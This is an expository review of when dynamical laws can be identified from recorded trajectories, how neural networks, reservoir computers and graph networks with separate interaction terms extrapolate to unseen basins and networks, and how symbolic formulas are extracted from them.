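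One might try to avoid this problem by using a model that cannot represent bumps. Networks built from the smooth function tanh cannot produce an exact bump, because they compute analytic functions. The values of an analytic function in any small open region determine it everywhere. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic. A bump function is not, because it is zero throughout one region but not everywhere.

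Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that a single trajectory identifies the true vector field among all continuous ones only if it passes arbitrarily close to every state. Much less can suffice if the field is known to be analytic. In a chaotic system, where nearby trajectories separate quickly, one trajectory can fill an attractor of complicated shape, and it then identifies the field if the attractor's dimension is greater than *n* − 1, where *n* is the dimension of the state space. The Lorenz system, a classic three-variable model of convection, just meets this condition because its attractor has a dimension of about 2.06.

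Shumaylov and colleagues also prove that if an analytic system conserves a quantity, as Lotka–Volterra does, no single trajectory identifies the system among analytic systems. The proof uses the construction from the first worked example. The conserved quantity minus its value on the recorded trajectory is zero along that trajectory, so multiplying this difference by any analytic u and adding the result to the law gives an analytic law that fits the trajectory equally well. Knowing the conservation law in advance can restore uniqueness, under further conditions on the vector field.

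### How much a recording has to explore

Shumaylov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Discovery Requires Chaos", and Gallo and colleagues tested a version of that idea for equation fitting. Earlier comparisons had used different systems with different amounts of chaos, so a method could do badly because of the dynamics or because the equation was harder. Gallo and colleagues used a single system, the Lorenz-84 model of the atmosphere, and changed only its forcing. This produced a fixed point, a small cycle, a large cycle and five chaotic regimes, all with the same functional form.

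Equations were fitted with SINDy and with PySR, an evolutionary search over formulas. The candidate terms were either the true ones alone or the true ones plus extras. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well each method recovered the true terms and their coefficients.

| Recording | Extra terms allowed (SINDy, PySR) | True terms only (SINDy, PySR) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | both at most 0.25 | 0, 0.49 |
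| Small cycle | 0.64, 0.89 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| Large cycle and chaotic regimes | both at least 0.98 | both at least 0.98 |

Data from the large cycle worked as well as chaotic data. More data did not help at the fixed point, even with 10,000 noise-free samples, because every sample is the same state and so gives the same equation. For example, a recording of the double-well system at rest at x = 1 shows only that the rate of change is zero there.

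The small cycle was sufficient to determine the law when only the true terms were allowed, but not when extra terms were allowed. The more a researcher already knows about the form of the law, the less of the state space a recording has to cover. This reconciles the two papers, since Shumaylov and colleagues considered much wider classes of candidates than a fixed library.

Gallo and colleagues also ran SINDy with every true term removed from its library. On two of the five small-cycle recordings, the fitted equation still predicted held-out data from the same cycle with an R² of 1.00. An equation that fits this well can still be wrong about the physics. For example, gravity and a spring can produce the same circular orbit, but if both pull with strength 1 at radius 1, gravity pulls with strength 0.25 at radius 2 and the spring with strength 2.

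Two candidate laws that differ only slightly at the recorded states can be told apart in principle, but doing so may take many samples. The number needed is proportional to the noise variance divided by the laws' mean squared difference at those states. If that difference is zero, no number of samples is enough.

### Recordings that remove the ambiguity

One remedy is to use transients, the stretches before a system settles, which researchers often discard. A damped oscillator ends at a single resting point, which gives almost no information about the law. Shumaylov and colleagues show that the spiral leading to that point identifies the law among analytic ones. Without damping, the trajectory would be a circle and the law would not be identifiable. Gallo and colleagues point out that transients help only if they visit states where the remaining candidate laws differ.

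We can do the same with a deliberate perturbation. If both ponds are resting at density 1 and we remove a tenth of the fish from one, the gap between their densities shrinks at a rate of about 1 + 2K. The gap halves in about 0.35 time units when K = 0.5 and in about 0.69 without coupling, so we can measure K from one small perturbation.

For a linear system dx/dt = Ax with d variables, a whole trajectory from x₀ identifies A if and only if the vectors x₀, Ax₀, …, A^(d−1)x₀ are linearly independent. Stanhope and colleagues derived this criterion in 2014, and *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* (2022) builds on it. In a system of two units that only exchange material, dx₁/dt = K(x₂ − x₁) and dx₂/dt = K(x₁ − x₂). If both units start at the same value, x₀ = (1, 1), then Ax₀ = (0, 0) and the trajectory does not identify A. If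 they start at (1, 0), then Ax₀ = (−K, K) and the trajectory identifies A for any K other than zero.

Sparse linear systems, in which most units do not interact, can be unidentifiable even though a randomly chosen A and x₀ almost always pass. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) therefore disputes the conclusion, common among practitioners, that linear systems are identifiable in general. For example, if a third unit changes at the rate ax₁ + bx₂, where x₁ and x₂ receive no input and stay constant, one recording reveals the sum but not a and b separately. In *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (2021), Qiu, Xu and colleagues conclude that without additional prior information, many random linear systems become practically unidentifiable as the number of variables grows. According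 to *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026), there is still relatively little theory for general vector fields without a fixed class of models.

In the standard setting for learning interaction laws, many particles move under forces that depend on the distance between each pair, and the aim is to learn that dependence, the interaction kernel. Each particle's recorded motion reflects the sum of its partners' effects, not any one of them. *Learning interaction kernels in stochastic systems of interacting particles from multiple trajectories* (2020) stresses that identifiability is not guaranteed even with infinitely many trajectories. A coercivity condition secures it by requiring any change to the kernel to change the particles' combined motion by at least a fixed proportion. This rules out kernel changes whose effects cancel when summed over a particle's partners.

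Proofs of this condition cover only some systems. *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles* (2019) proves it for linear systems in general, but for nonlinear ones only with three particles, certain kernels and a stationary initial distribution. *On the coercivity condition in the learning of interacting particle systems* (Li and Lu, 2020) extends the proof to any number of particles in random systems, again for a particular class of kernels. Even where the condition holds, it determines the kernel only at distances that occur in the recordings. If no two recorded particles ever came closer than 1, the force at a distance of 0.5 is undetermined.

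Recordings from several basins rule out the false attractors in the negative theorem, but only where the new trajectories pass. These trajectories have to spread over each basin, because a bump can be added to the law in any open region they miss.

To predict the effect of a new coupling strength, a model needs recordings made at different coupling strengths. In the halved-β example, the prey's rate of change at (3, 1.5) went from 0 to 2.25. If the rate is a linear function of β, these two values determine it at that point. The slope is (0 − 2.25)/(1 − 0.5) = −4.5, which is −xy, and the rate at β = 0 is 4.5, which is αx. If the form of this dependence is unknown, we can add (β − 1)(β − 0.5)u(x, y) to the law for any smooth u, and it will still fit both sets of recordings perfectly.

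## Which of the fitting models training selects

Many models can fit the same training data. The one a network learns depends on its random initial parameters, which are usually small, and on the path the optimiser takes from there.

### Three models and one missing attractor

Göring and colleagues tested this on the Duffing system, a damped particle that comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. They used four trajectories from one basin to train a reservoir computer with 500 nodes, a neural ODE with two hidden layers of 40 units, and a piecewise-linear recurrent network. They trained each kind of model 50 times, then started the trained models from a grid of states that covered both basins.

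All three kinds of model reproduced the training trajectories but missed the attractor in the other basin. When Göring and colleagues trained the same architectures on trajectories from both basins, the models reproduced both attractors, with statistical errors (a measure of mismatch in long-run behaviour) of only 0.0014 to 0.0027. So some parameter values reproduce both attractors, but training on one basin does not find them. Göring and colleagues studied the recurrent network to find out why.

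### Most networks start with one attractor

A recurrent network is a dynamical system even before training, so it already has attractors. A single unit with the update z → w·tanh(z) shows how they depend on the weights. If w is 0.5, every starting value shrinks to zero. If w is 2, zero is unstable and the unit settles at about 1.92 or −1.92, depending on the sign of its starting value.

Göring and colleagues drew random networks with different gains, which scale the spread of the initial weights. They ran each network from many starting states and measured how varied the end states were. At a gain of 0.3, a typical choice, every network had a single equilibrium. Higher gains produced several attractors or more complicated attractors, but those networks were almost impossible to train. In practice, then, training starts from a network with one attractor, and fitting recordings from one basin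 does not require adding another.

### Unlearning a basin

To test whether a better starting point would help, Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already modelled both basins correctly and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The statistical error hardly changed on that basin but rose about 20-fold on the other.

A network uses the same parameters across the whole state space, so a change that slightly improves the fit in one basin also alters the vector field or flow map elsewhere. Once the second basin is missing from the loss, training doesn't penalise a worse fit there. It is less obvious why the optimiser changed the parameters at all, since the networks already fitted the first basin well.

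The answer seems to be that they were not at a minimum of the loss. At a minimum, the loss rises or stays level in every direction. At a saddle point it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a mountain pass. Göring and colleagues counted the directions of each kind at the parameters that got both basins right, averaging over five networks:

| Curvature of the loss | Data from both basins | Data from one basin |
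|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Downwards | 150 | 90 |

These parameters were at a saddle point of the loss with either dataset. Removing the second basin from the training data took away 69 of the upward-curving directions that had held the network in place. Göring and colleagues conclude that this gives the optimiser new ways to leave. But the number of downward directions also fell, so their explanation depends mainly on the extra flat directions, along which the parameters can drift with almost no increase in loss.

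### Narrow minima

Göring and colleagues also compared networks trained on one basin with networks trained on both, matching the two groups to have about the same error on one trajectory that both had trained on. They shifted the parameters in random directions and measured how far the parameters could move before the loss on that trajectory rose by 5%. On average, this distance was shorter for the networks that got both basins right, so their minima were narrower.

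This is the reverse of the usual finding for i.i.d. data, where training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution and wide minima tend to generalise better, although some researchers dispute this. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser, estimates the slope from a few examples at a time, so its steps are noisy. The noise knocks the parameters out of a narrow minimum more easily than out of a wide one. This preference for wide minima, which helps on i.i.d. data, may therefore steer training away from models with the second basin. The evidence for this is a correlation, and Göring and colleagues suggest it only as a possible further cause.

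### Early failures of reservoir computers

Reservoir computers avoid some of these problems because the regression that fits their readout has a single best solution and no saddle points. Even so, early attempts to predict unseen basins with them went badly.

In *Learning unseen coexisting attractors*, Gauthier, Fischer and Röhm (2022) report that their earlier, traditional reservoir computer had only modest success on a four-variable system with three attractors. They had much more success with a "next-generation" reservoir computer, which replaces the random network with a regression on recent states and their products. Trained on one attractor, it predicted the other two. This is the favourable case where the library contains the right terms, since the regression and the true equations both have only constant, linear and quadratic terms.

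Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, used a harder system, an iron bob that swings above three magnets and comes to rest at one of them. They trained a standard reservoir computer on a single trajectory and tested whether it could reproduce that trajectory. The model succeeded only after a warm-up on about six time units of true data, by which time the bob was almost trapped at its final magnet.

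Next-generation reservoirs needed almost no warm-up, but their accuracy depended on the terms in the regression. With 1,000 generic bell-shaped functions of position, they predicted the right magnet for 53.4% of starting states, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. With the exact force terms, they reached 98.6%. Shifting the assumed magnet positions by up to 0.01, about 1% of the distance between magnets, cut accuracy to below 50%.

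### Reservoir computers that predict unseen basins

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, then reported that standard reservoir computers can predict unseen basins without built-in knowledge of the equations. Their Duffing system has the same constants as the one on which the models of Göring and colleagues failed.

They trained a 75-node reservoir on ten short trajectories from one basin. They ran the reservoir on each trajectory separately, dropped the first few reservoir states, and pooled the rest in one regression. The regression minimises

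(mean squared error) + α‖W‖²

where W is the matrix of readout weights and α is a small constant, so it prefers small weights among those that fit about equally well. They also added a little noise to the training inputs. To make a prediction, they fed in the first ten points of a new trajectory and then let the reservoir run on its own outputs.

In a sample of 36 predictions from both basins, one went to the wrong attractor. With only the particle's position as input, the reservoir identified the unseen attractor on a grid of 22,500 starting states and made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the basins.

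Norton and colleagues drew the starting positions and velocities of the training trajectories from between −10 and 10. When they narrowed this range to ±8 or ±6, the reservoir still found the unseen attractor but made errors at distant starting states. At ±4 it missed the attractor and predicted a false one near x = 1.11. Even a large number of trajectories did not solve the problem at this range.

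For the magnetic pendulum, the reservoir had 2,500 nodes and was trained on 100 trajectories from one of the three basins. Given two time units of true data, it predicted the right magnet for 67% of starting states. Choosing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of that data was right 47% of the time. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at a false attractor. In one of the unseen basins, however, the reservoir predicted a small endless cycle around the magnet instead of rest.

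### Why this does not contradict the theorem

The negative theorem allows some fitting models to get an unseen basin right as well. Norton and colleagues found a training procedure that often selects one, which is evidence of a helpful inductive bias. They agree that such a bias is necessary and suggest that it comes from the preference for small readout weights, which may favour simpler functions, but they leave testing this to future work. In the run with a range of ±4, the reservoir failed in a way the theorem also allows, with a false attractor where it had no data.

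A short calculation suggests another part of the explanation. The energy of the Duffing particle is

E = y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40

A particle at rest has an energy of −2.5 at the bottom of each valley and 0 on the ridge between them. One released from rest at x = −10 has an energy of 200. It crosses the ridge several times before friction traps it, so its recorded path passes over both valleys wherever it ends. At x = 3.16, the bottom of the second valley, the acceleration is −0.5y, where y is the velocity. If the recordings include positive and negative velocities at that position, a model only has to interpolate between them to find that a particle at rest there stays at rest. The training data surround this resting point even though they contain no trajectory that ends in the second valley.

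Trajectories that start within ±4 have an energy of at most 8, which friction uses up in about one swing, so few of them provide much information about the other valley. This fits another result of Norton and colleagues. Although the reservoir could predict an unseen basin, its accuracy fell when the test states were further out than the training states.

The same reasoning may help explain why Göring and colleagues' reservoir failed. They recorded each trajectory for 40 time units. Duffing oscillations near a resting point shrink as e^(−0.25t), so the particle is almost at rest in the second half of such a recording. Norton and colleagues used only the first 5 time units, when the particle moves fastest and furthest. Their reservoir was also smaller, had a penalty on large weights, and received ten true points instead of one before each prediction. Neither study isolates the effect of each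 difference.

Good predictions also do not guarantee that the rest of a reservoir's state space is right. *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) describes a reservoir that reproduced two chaotic attractors but also had stable fixed points not in the training data. In *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing* (2026), Zaman, Khan and de Jong trained reservoirs on a chaotic system with no equilibria, but some of the reservoirs had equilibria anyway. In one example, adding transients to the training data moved the false equilibrium without removing it.

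### How plain networks extrapolate

A network's behaviour far from its data depends largely on its activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The most common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The function a ReLU network computes is therefore made of flat pieces joined at creases. Training puts the creases where they help fit the data, and beyond the data the last piece continues in a straight line.

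Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a very wide two-layer ReLU network becomes linear along any straight line away from the origin. In their experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line fitted the network's outputs with an R² above 0.99. Such a network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but only if the training data cover every direction from the origin.

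Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on x² between −3 and 3 and tested them out to 6. A ReLU network that matches the slope of 6 at x = 3 continues as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, also grew along nearly straight lines on both sides.

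ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, but the interaction term xy equals x² whenever the two densities are equal, so a network trained on small populations will underestimate predation when both populations are large. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, a 2026 paper, measures the effect on two units that obey dxᵢ/dt = F − Bxᵢ − Rxᵢxⱼ. A plain network trained on states between 0.4 and 1.2 had an error of 0.5% inside that range and 24.4% in the surrounding region from 0 to 2.

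Networks extrapolate well when their built-in shape matches the target. A ReLU network can continue |x| correctly because |x| consists of two straight lines, and Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolate tanh functions if the training range is wide enough. Rocha and colleagues discuss evidence that networks with many inputs and normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, tend to drift towards a constant output far from the training data instead of continuing along a slope. A learned vector field that did this would predict roughly the same rate of change at every distant state.

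### How errors grow in a rollout

An error in the vector field affects every later step of a rollout. If e is the gap between the predicted and true states, then while e is small,

de/dt ≈ Je + δ

where J is the Jacobian and δ is the model's error in the rate of change at the current state. The first term carries old errors forward and the second adds new ones.

In the double-well equation, J is −2 at the attractor x = 1. A constant error of δ = 0.01 there leads to a gap of only 0.005 between the predicted and true states, because the dynamics keep pulling the state back. Near x = 2, J is +1 and the gap grows. At x = 2.005 the true rate of change is about 0.005, so the state climbs to 3. A model whose rate is too low by 0.01 has a squared error of only 0.0001, but it gives a rate of −0.005 at that point, so its state falls to 1, the wrong attractor.

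Errors also grow because they can push the state out of the training data, where δ is larger. Suppose a model's error is 0.01 on the training trajectory and 0.01 + r² at a distance r from it, and always points away from the trajectory. If the true dynamics neither shrink nor amplify deviations, then dr/dt = 0.01 + r². This makes r about 0.16 after 10 time units and 1.41 after 15, whereas a constant error of 0.01 would give 0.10 and 0.15.

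Zhang and Cornelius found that rollouts of next-generation reservoirs could end at the wrong magnet even when they started from states in the training data. One-step predictions were almost perfect, but small errors accumulated over the rollout. Models with polynomial terms also fitted the training data very well, but most of their rollouts diverged to infinity because polynomials grow steeply outside the range of the data.

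A ReLU neural ODE can diverge for a related reason. Far from the data its vector field is linear, dx/dt = Wx + b, and if W has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, most rollouts that stay in that region grow exponentially. Göring and colleagues trained ReLU neural ODEs on one basin of a system with two chaotic attractors, and many of the trajectories predicted from their test grid of starting states diverged, possibly for this reason.

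## Models that represent interactions as separate terms

A plain neural network extrapolates badly when its built-in form does not match the law governing the system. For a system of many parts, researchers often know part of the law's form in advance, namely that each unit's rate of change is the sum of its self-dynamics, L(xᵢ), and its interactions with other units, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Q(xᵢ, xⱼ). A model can use the same form, with one neural network for L and another for Q, and add their outputs as in the formula.

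### One rate of change, step by step

Three towns lie in a row, with roads from town 2 to towns 1 and 3. Their infected shares are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. As before, L(x) = −x and Q = D(1 − xᵢ)xⱼ, here with D = 2. A model that has learned both functions perfectly computes the rates of change as follows.

1. The self-dynamics network takes each town's share and outputs −0.1, −0.5 and −0.2.
2. The interaction network takes each pair of connected towns, once in each direction. Town 1 receives 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 from town 2. Town 2 receives 0.1 from town 1 and 0.2 from town 3. Town 3 receives 0.8 from town 2.
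3. The model adds up what each town receives, which gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8.
4. It adds the self-dynamics, and the rates of change are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6.

The researcher supplies A, which has a zero for towns 1 and 3 because no road joins them. Training compares only the final rates, or the trajectories a solver computes from them, with the recordings. The recordings do not contain L and Q separately, so the optimiser has to find a division between L and Q that fits the recordings.

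The most general form of the interaction network takes both states as inputs and outputs Q. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin instead use two small networks with 30 outputs each, one for the receiving unit and one for its neighbour. The model multiplies matching outputs, adds the products over all neighbours, and takes a weighted sum of the 30 totals. The epidemic interaction is a single product, (1 − xᵢ) times Dxⱼ. Heat flow between two bodies, B(xⱼ − xᵢ), is the sum of two products, 1 times Bxⱼ and −Bxᵢ times 1. Hu and colleagues add the two forms of network together, so their model can learn interactions of either kind.

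When units follow different rules, the model needs more networks. To model a predator chasing a swarm of prey, Hu and colleagues used separate self-dynamics networks for predator and prey, and separate interaction networks for the predator's effect on prey, the prey's effect on the predator, and the prey's effect on each other.

### Where the design came from

Physicists who study networks wrote equations of this form well before anyone fitted neural networks to them. Barzel and Barabási analysed a broad class of these equations in 2013. Laber and colleagues name the version in which Q is a function of xᵢ times a function of xⱼ after Barzel and Barabási.

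In machine learning, the design came from attempts to simulate objects. In 2016 Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues published interaction networks, which combine a message network and an update network. According to Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Newtonian mechanics inspired this structure. The messages correspond to forces, their sum to the net force, and the update network to the rule that acceleration is force divided by mass. Graph networks generalised interaction networks, and the water simulator of Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues is a graph network.

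All these models need information about which units interact. Neural relational inference, which Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates the connections from the trajectories while learning the dynamics. More recent methods also infer other hidden properties. For example, in *Decomposing heterogeneous dynamical systems with graph neural networks*, Allier, Schneider and colleagues (2024) learned the interaction rules of simulated particles together with the hidden differences between the particles.

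### Why separate terms should help

First, a shared interaction function gets more training examples than a function of the whole state. In one experiment, Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin trained on 5,000 states of a network with 100 units, where each pair had a link with probability 0.1. There are about 990 directed links, so the 5,000 states give the neural network that models interactions about five million inputs. A single neural network that takes the joint state of all 100 units would get only 5,000 inputs, each with 100 dimensions.

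Representing interactions as separate pairwise terms also helps a model generalise to new combinations of familiar values. If ten units can each be low or high, there are 1,024 joint states, and a network that takes the joint state as input has to learn or extrapolate the rates in each. A pairwise model only has to learn the interaction for four kinds of pair (low–low, low–high, high–low and high–high), and a few recordings may contain them all.

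Separating the interactions also reduces the number of laws that fit the data. In the double-well example, a false bump in the unvisited basin did not increase the training loss. A neural network that takes the joint state of ten units as input can have a false bump at any unrecorded combination of the ten values. The separated model cannot represent a term that depends on three units at once, and a bump in Q at one pair of values changes the rates wherever two interacting units take those values. Such a bump can go undetected only if that pair of values is absent from the data or the bump's effects cancel. Bumps outside the recorded range of values are still possible.

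The same trained model can also run on a larger or rewired network. Laber and colleagues trained models on 64 units and tested them on up to 8,192. The error did not increase substantially for any of their five systems when all units had similar numbers of neighbours, but networks with highly connected hubs were much harder. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026), a model of simulated neurons transferred to networks with changed connections or a different mix of neuron types.

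A theorem supports this for a simple case. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) studies heat flow between cells. If a one-layer graph network has an error below ε on every training graph, its error on any other graph is below

ε(4 + 4/Δt + N)

where Δt is the time step and N is the largest number of neighbours in the training graphs. With ε = 0.001, Δt = 0.1 and N = 4, the bound is 0.048. The proof uses training graphs in which one cell has a temperature of 1 and everything else is 0. These determine the model's weights one at a time, to within a small error. The model is linear, so accurate weights make it accurate everywhere. The bound becomes loose for small time steps, and it does not carry over to nonlinear interactions.

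Separate terms also let a researcher change a coupling by hand. In the halved-β example, multiplying the output of the prey's interaction network by 0.5 gives the correct new rate. A joint network outputs only the total, so its interaction term cannot be halved separately. Setting an entry of A to zero also removes an interaction. These edits give the right answer only if training has split the total correctly between L and Q, and the loss does not directly penalise an incorrect split.

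### Extending a two-unit vector field

Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin start with a small example, two proteins that obey

dx₁/dt = F − Bx₁ᵇ + Rx₂

dx₂/dt = F − Bx₂ᵇ + Rx₁

Two models were trained on 200 states, nearly all with values between 0.3 and 1. The model with separate interaction terms had an accurate vector field well beyond that range, while the comparison model's field was wrong outside it.

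Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin attribute the difference to symmetry. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the equations unchanged, and their model has this property built in. But symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because the swap maps the square of training states onto itself and so gives no information about states outside it. The comparison model may also have had the same symmetry. The main text calls it a feed-forward network, but the supplement calls it SAGEConv, a standard graph network that treats all units alike. The separate terms are a better explanation. The functions −Bxᵇ and Rx each have one variable and a simple shape, so they are easier to continue a little way past the data.

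In a similar test with heat flow between two units, the model was trained on values between 0 and 1 and tested on values up to 2. Its error grew steadily with distance from the training range.

### Changing the network

The main experiments use five systems in which each unit's state is a single number: heat flow, protein interactions (mass-action kinetics), gene regulation (the Michaelis–Menten equation), population dynamics and an epidemic. The training states were random values between 0 and 1 on a single network of 100 units with link probability 0.1. On the training data, errors were below 3% of the true rate of change for all five systems. They were similar on test states from a differently shaped distribution over the same range.

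Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin then replaced the network with new networks of 100 units. The first two columns of numbers below give the error in the rate of change on these networks. The last two come from a separate experiment, in which they trained on five short trajectories of a 10-unit network and forecast whole trajectories from new starting states.

| System | New network, link probability 0.1 | New network, link probability 0.6 | Forecast, same 10 units | Forecast, new network of 15 units |
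|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 0.80% | 0.72% | 0.14% | 0.19% |
| Protein interactions | 0.56% | 0.48% | 0.39% | 0.56% |
| Gene regulation | 1.80% | 2.66% | 4.02% | 5.07% |
| Population dynamics | 2.59% | 1.27% | 0.54% | 1.60% |
| Epidemic | 0.29% | 0.87% | 1.75% | 2.62% |

Raising the link probability from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the average number of neighbours from about 10 to about 59, yet the errors stay below 3%. For population dynamics the error halves, probably because it is a relative error. In that system L = −2x³ and Q = 0.3xⱼ^1.5, so with random states L averages −0.5 and each neighbour contributes 0.12. The interactions add up to about 1.2 with 10 neighbours and 7.1 with 59, so an error in L matters much less on the denser network.

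This is strong evidence that the model learned L and Q accurately between 0 and 1, but weaker evidence that it would work in real use. The test states were random values between 0 and 1 for every network, whereas the states a real system reaches depend on its network. If every unit has k neighbours, the population model settles where 2x³ = 0.3k·x^1.5, which gives x ≈ 1.3 for 10 neighbours and x ≈ 4.3 for 59. A forecast on the denser network would therefore soon leave the training range.

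The forecasts for 15 units follow the system's actual states, but the new network was not very different for any single unit, because the average number of neighbours only fell from 4.5 (ten units, link probability 0.5) to 4.2 (15 units, link probability 0.3).

Changing the starting states did more damage. When Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin shifted them further and further above the training range, the forecast error rose steadily for all five systems. (They also propose a test, based on disagreement among many trained networks, to warn of this.)

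The model was also applied to simulated activity in 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, connected by the worm's real wiring. After training on one trajectory, it forecast a new one accurately for one of the two neurons shown in detail. For the other, the forecast was reasonable for the first cycle and then diverged.

### Comparison with standard graph networks

Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin argue that three properties make a graph network generalise on such systems.

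A model can use separate terms for a unit's own state and for the influence of its neighbours. Some graph networks instead pool a unit's state with its neighbours' states, so in an epidemic they cannot treat recovery differently from infection by neighbours.

The model must also calculate each town's rate of change from only that town and its direct neighbours. In the three-town example, town 3 has no direct effect on town 1, because its infections have to reach town 2 first. A graph network with two layers passes information two steps along the network each time it calculates a rate of change, which lets town 3 affect town 1 immediately. Such a model can learn a shortcut that fits the training network but fails on a different one.

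To represent many interactions, including infection and predation, a model must be able to form products such as xᵢxⱼ. A single layer of an ordinary graph network adds transformed states, so it does not easily form these products.

They compared a reduced version of their model, with 242 parameters, against five standard graph networks: SAGEConv, GraphConv, ResGatedGraphConv, GATConv and ChebConv. The standard networks had three layers and between 2,131 and 18,421 parameters. All the models were trained on 200 states of a 10-unit network with link probability 0.5. The table gives their errors on a new network of 120 units with link probability 0.2. For the standard networks, it shows only the best of the five on each system, first with three layers and then with one.

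| System | Separate terms | Best standard network, three layers | Best standard network, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 3.5% | 24.3% | 31.9% |
| Protein interactions | 3.1% | 34.3% | 17.4% |
| Gene regulation | 5.3% | 58.0% | 7.5% |
| Population dynamics | 9.5% | 32.3% | 8.6% |
| Epidemic | 0.9% | 27.0% | 21.2% |

Poor fit to the training data does not explain why the standard networks failed. On four of the five systems, the three-layer ResGatedGraphConv had a lower training error than the model with separate terms, for example 2.0% against 3.9% for protein interactions.

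The results support the first two properties well. The best results among the standard networks all came from GraphConv and ResGatedGraphConv, the two that separate a unit from its neighbours, and removing layers lowered the best error on four of the five systems. The evidence for products is weaker. With one layer, ResGatedGraphConv multiplies states, unlike GraphConv, but their errors on the epidemic were similar, at 21.2% and 23.5%.

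Where the nonlinear functions are applied probably matters too. In the model with separate terms, the nonlinear networks act on individual states, and everything after the sum over neighbours is linear, so going from 4.5 neighbours to 24 only adds more terms like those seen in training. In a typical graph network, a nonlinear function acts on the sum, and a sum over 24 neighbours is far outside the range of inputs that function was trained on.

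Generalising to new states was again harder than generalising to a new network. When the test states lay between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of between 0 and 1, the error of the model with separate terms on the epidemic system rose from 0.65% to 15.2%. The model still beat the three-layer networks on four systems, but ChebConv did slightly better on gene regulation, with an error of 13.2% against 15.7%.

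### Turning the learned interaction into a formula

The learned functions L and Q are still neural networks, so they have the usual extrapolation problems. Suppose Q is an attraction of strength 1/r², and the training data contain distances r from 1 to 3. A ReLU network that matches the force and its slope at r = 3 continues in a straight line and gives −0.11 at r = 6, which is a repulsion, while the true attraction is 0.028. The formula 1/r² extrapolates correctly to any distance.

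Q has few inputs, which makes it a good target for symbolic regression, the search for a short formula that fits given data. Cranmer and colleagues give the example of a law made of two nested functions, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations. Training a neural network for each function first, and then fitting a formula to each network, reduces the search to about two billion candidates.

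*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a trained graph network. A 2020 follow-up extended this to six force laws, using simulations of 4 or 8 particles. It trained the graph network to predict each particle's acceleration and tested whether the network's messages corresponded to forces.

Cranmer and colleagues tested whether the messages in graph networks trained to predict accelerations matched the true forces. They fitted the largest message components with a combination of the true force components. When messages had 100 components and no further constraint, R² was at most 0.036 in all eight simulations they compared, so a graph network can learn to predict accelerations without any of its parts matching a force. When messages had only as many components as there were spatial dimensions, R² was between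 0.947 and 1.000. A penalty that pushes unneeded components towards zero also worked for springs and gravity-like forces, but not for electric charges, where R² was at most 0.004.

Even a successful message is usually a rotated or stretched version of the force, because the update network can undo the change. For two-dimensional springs, symbolic regression on one message component gave

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

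where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). Since Δx/r and Δy/r give the direction of the spring, the expression equals r − 1 times a combination of the direction's components. That is the law of a spring with a natural length of 1.

### Whether the formula generalises better than the network

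Cranmer and colleagues compared how well a graph network and a formula extracted from it extrapolate on a problem from cosmology. The task, which is not dynamical, is to predict how dense the surroundings of a clump of dark matter are from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby clumps. They removed the 20% of clumps with the densest surroundings and trained the network on the rest. The network's error was 0.063 on the training data and 0.142 on the removed clumps, while the formula's was 0.081 and 0.089.

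Later work has focused on finding the right formula for the dynamics, and usually compares the result with those of other formula-finding methods, not with the network the formula came from. Hu and colleagues trained separate self-dynamics and interaction networks on six simulated systems and converted each network into a formula. Formulas drawn from a general graph network were good for the Lotka–Volterra, epidemic and biochemical systems, but poor for gene regulation, neurons and mutualistic species. When the same search program, PySR, was applied to the separated networks, it recovered equations of the right form for all six systems. This is good evidence that the separation itself helped.

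A formula also has constants that a researcher can vary, unlike a neural network fitted at one value of those constants. Hu and colleagues recovered the equations of coupled Rössler systems and then varied the constant c in them from 1 to 6. The long-run behaviour changed from a simple cycle, through repeated doublings of its period, to chaos, as it does in the true system.

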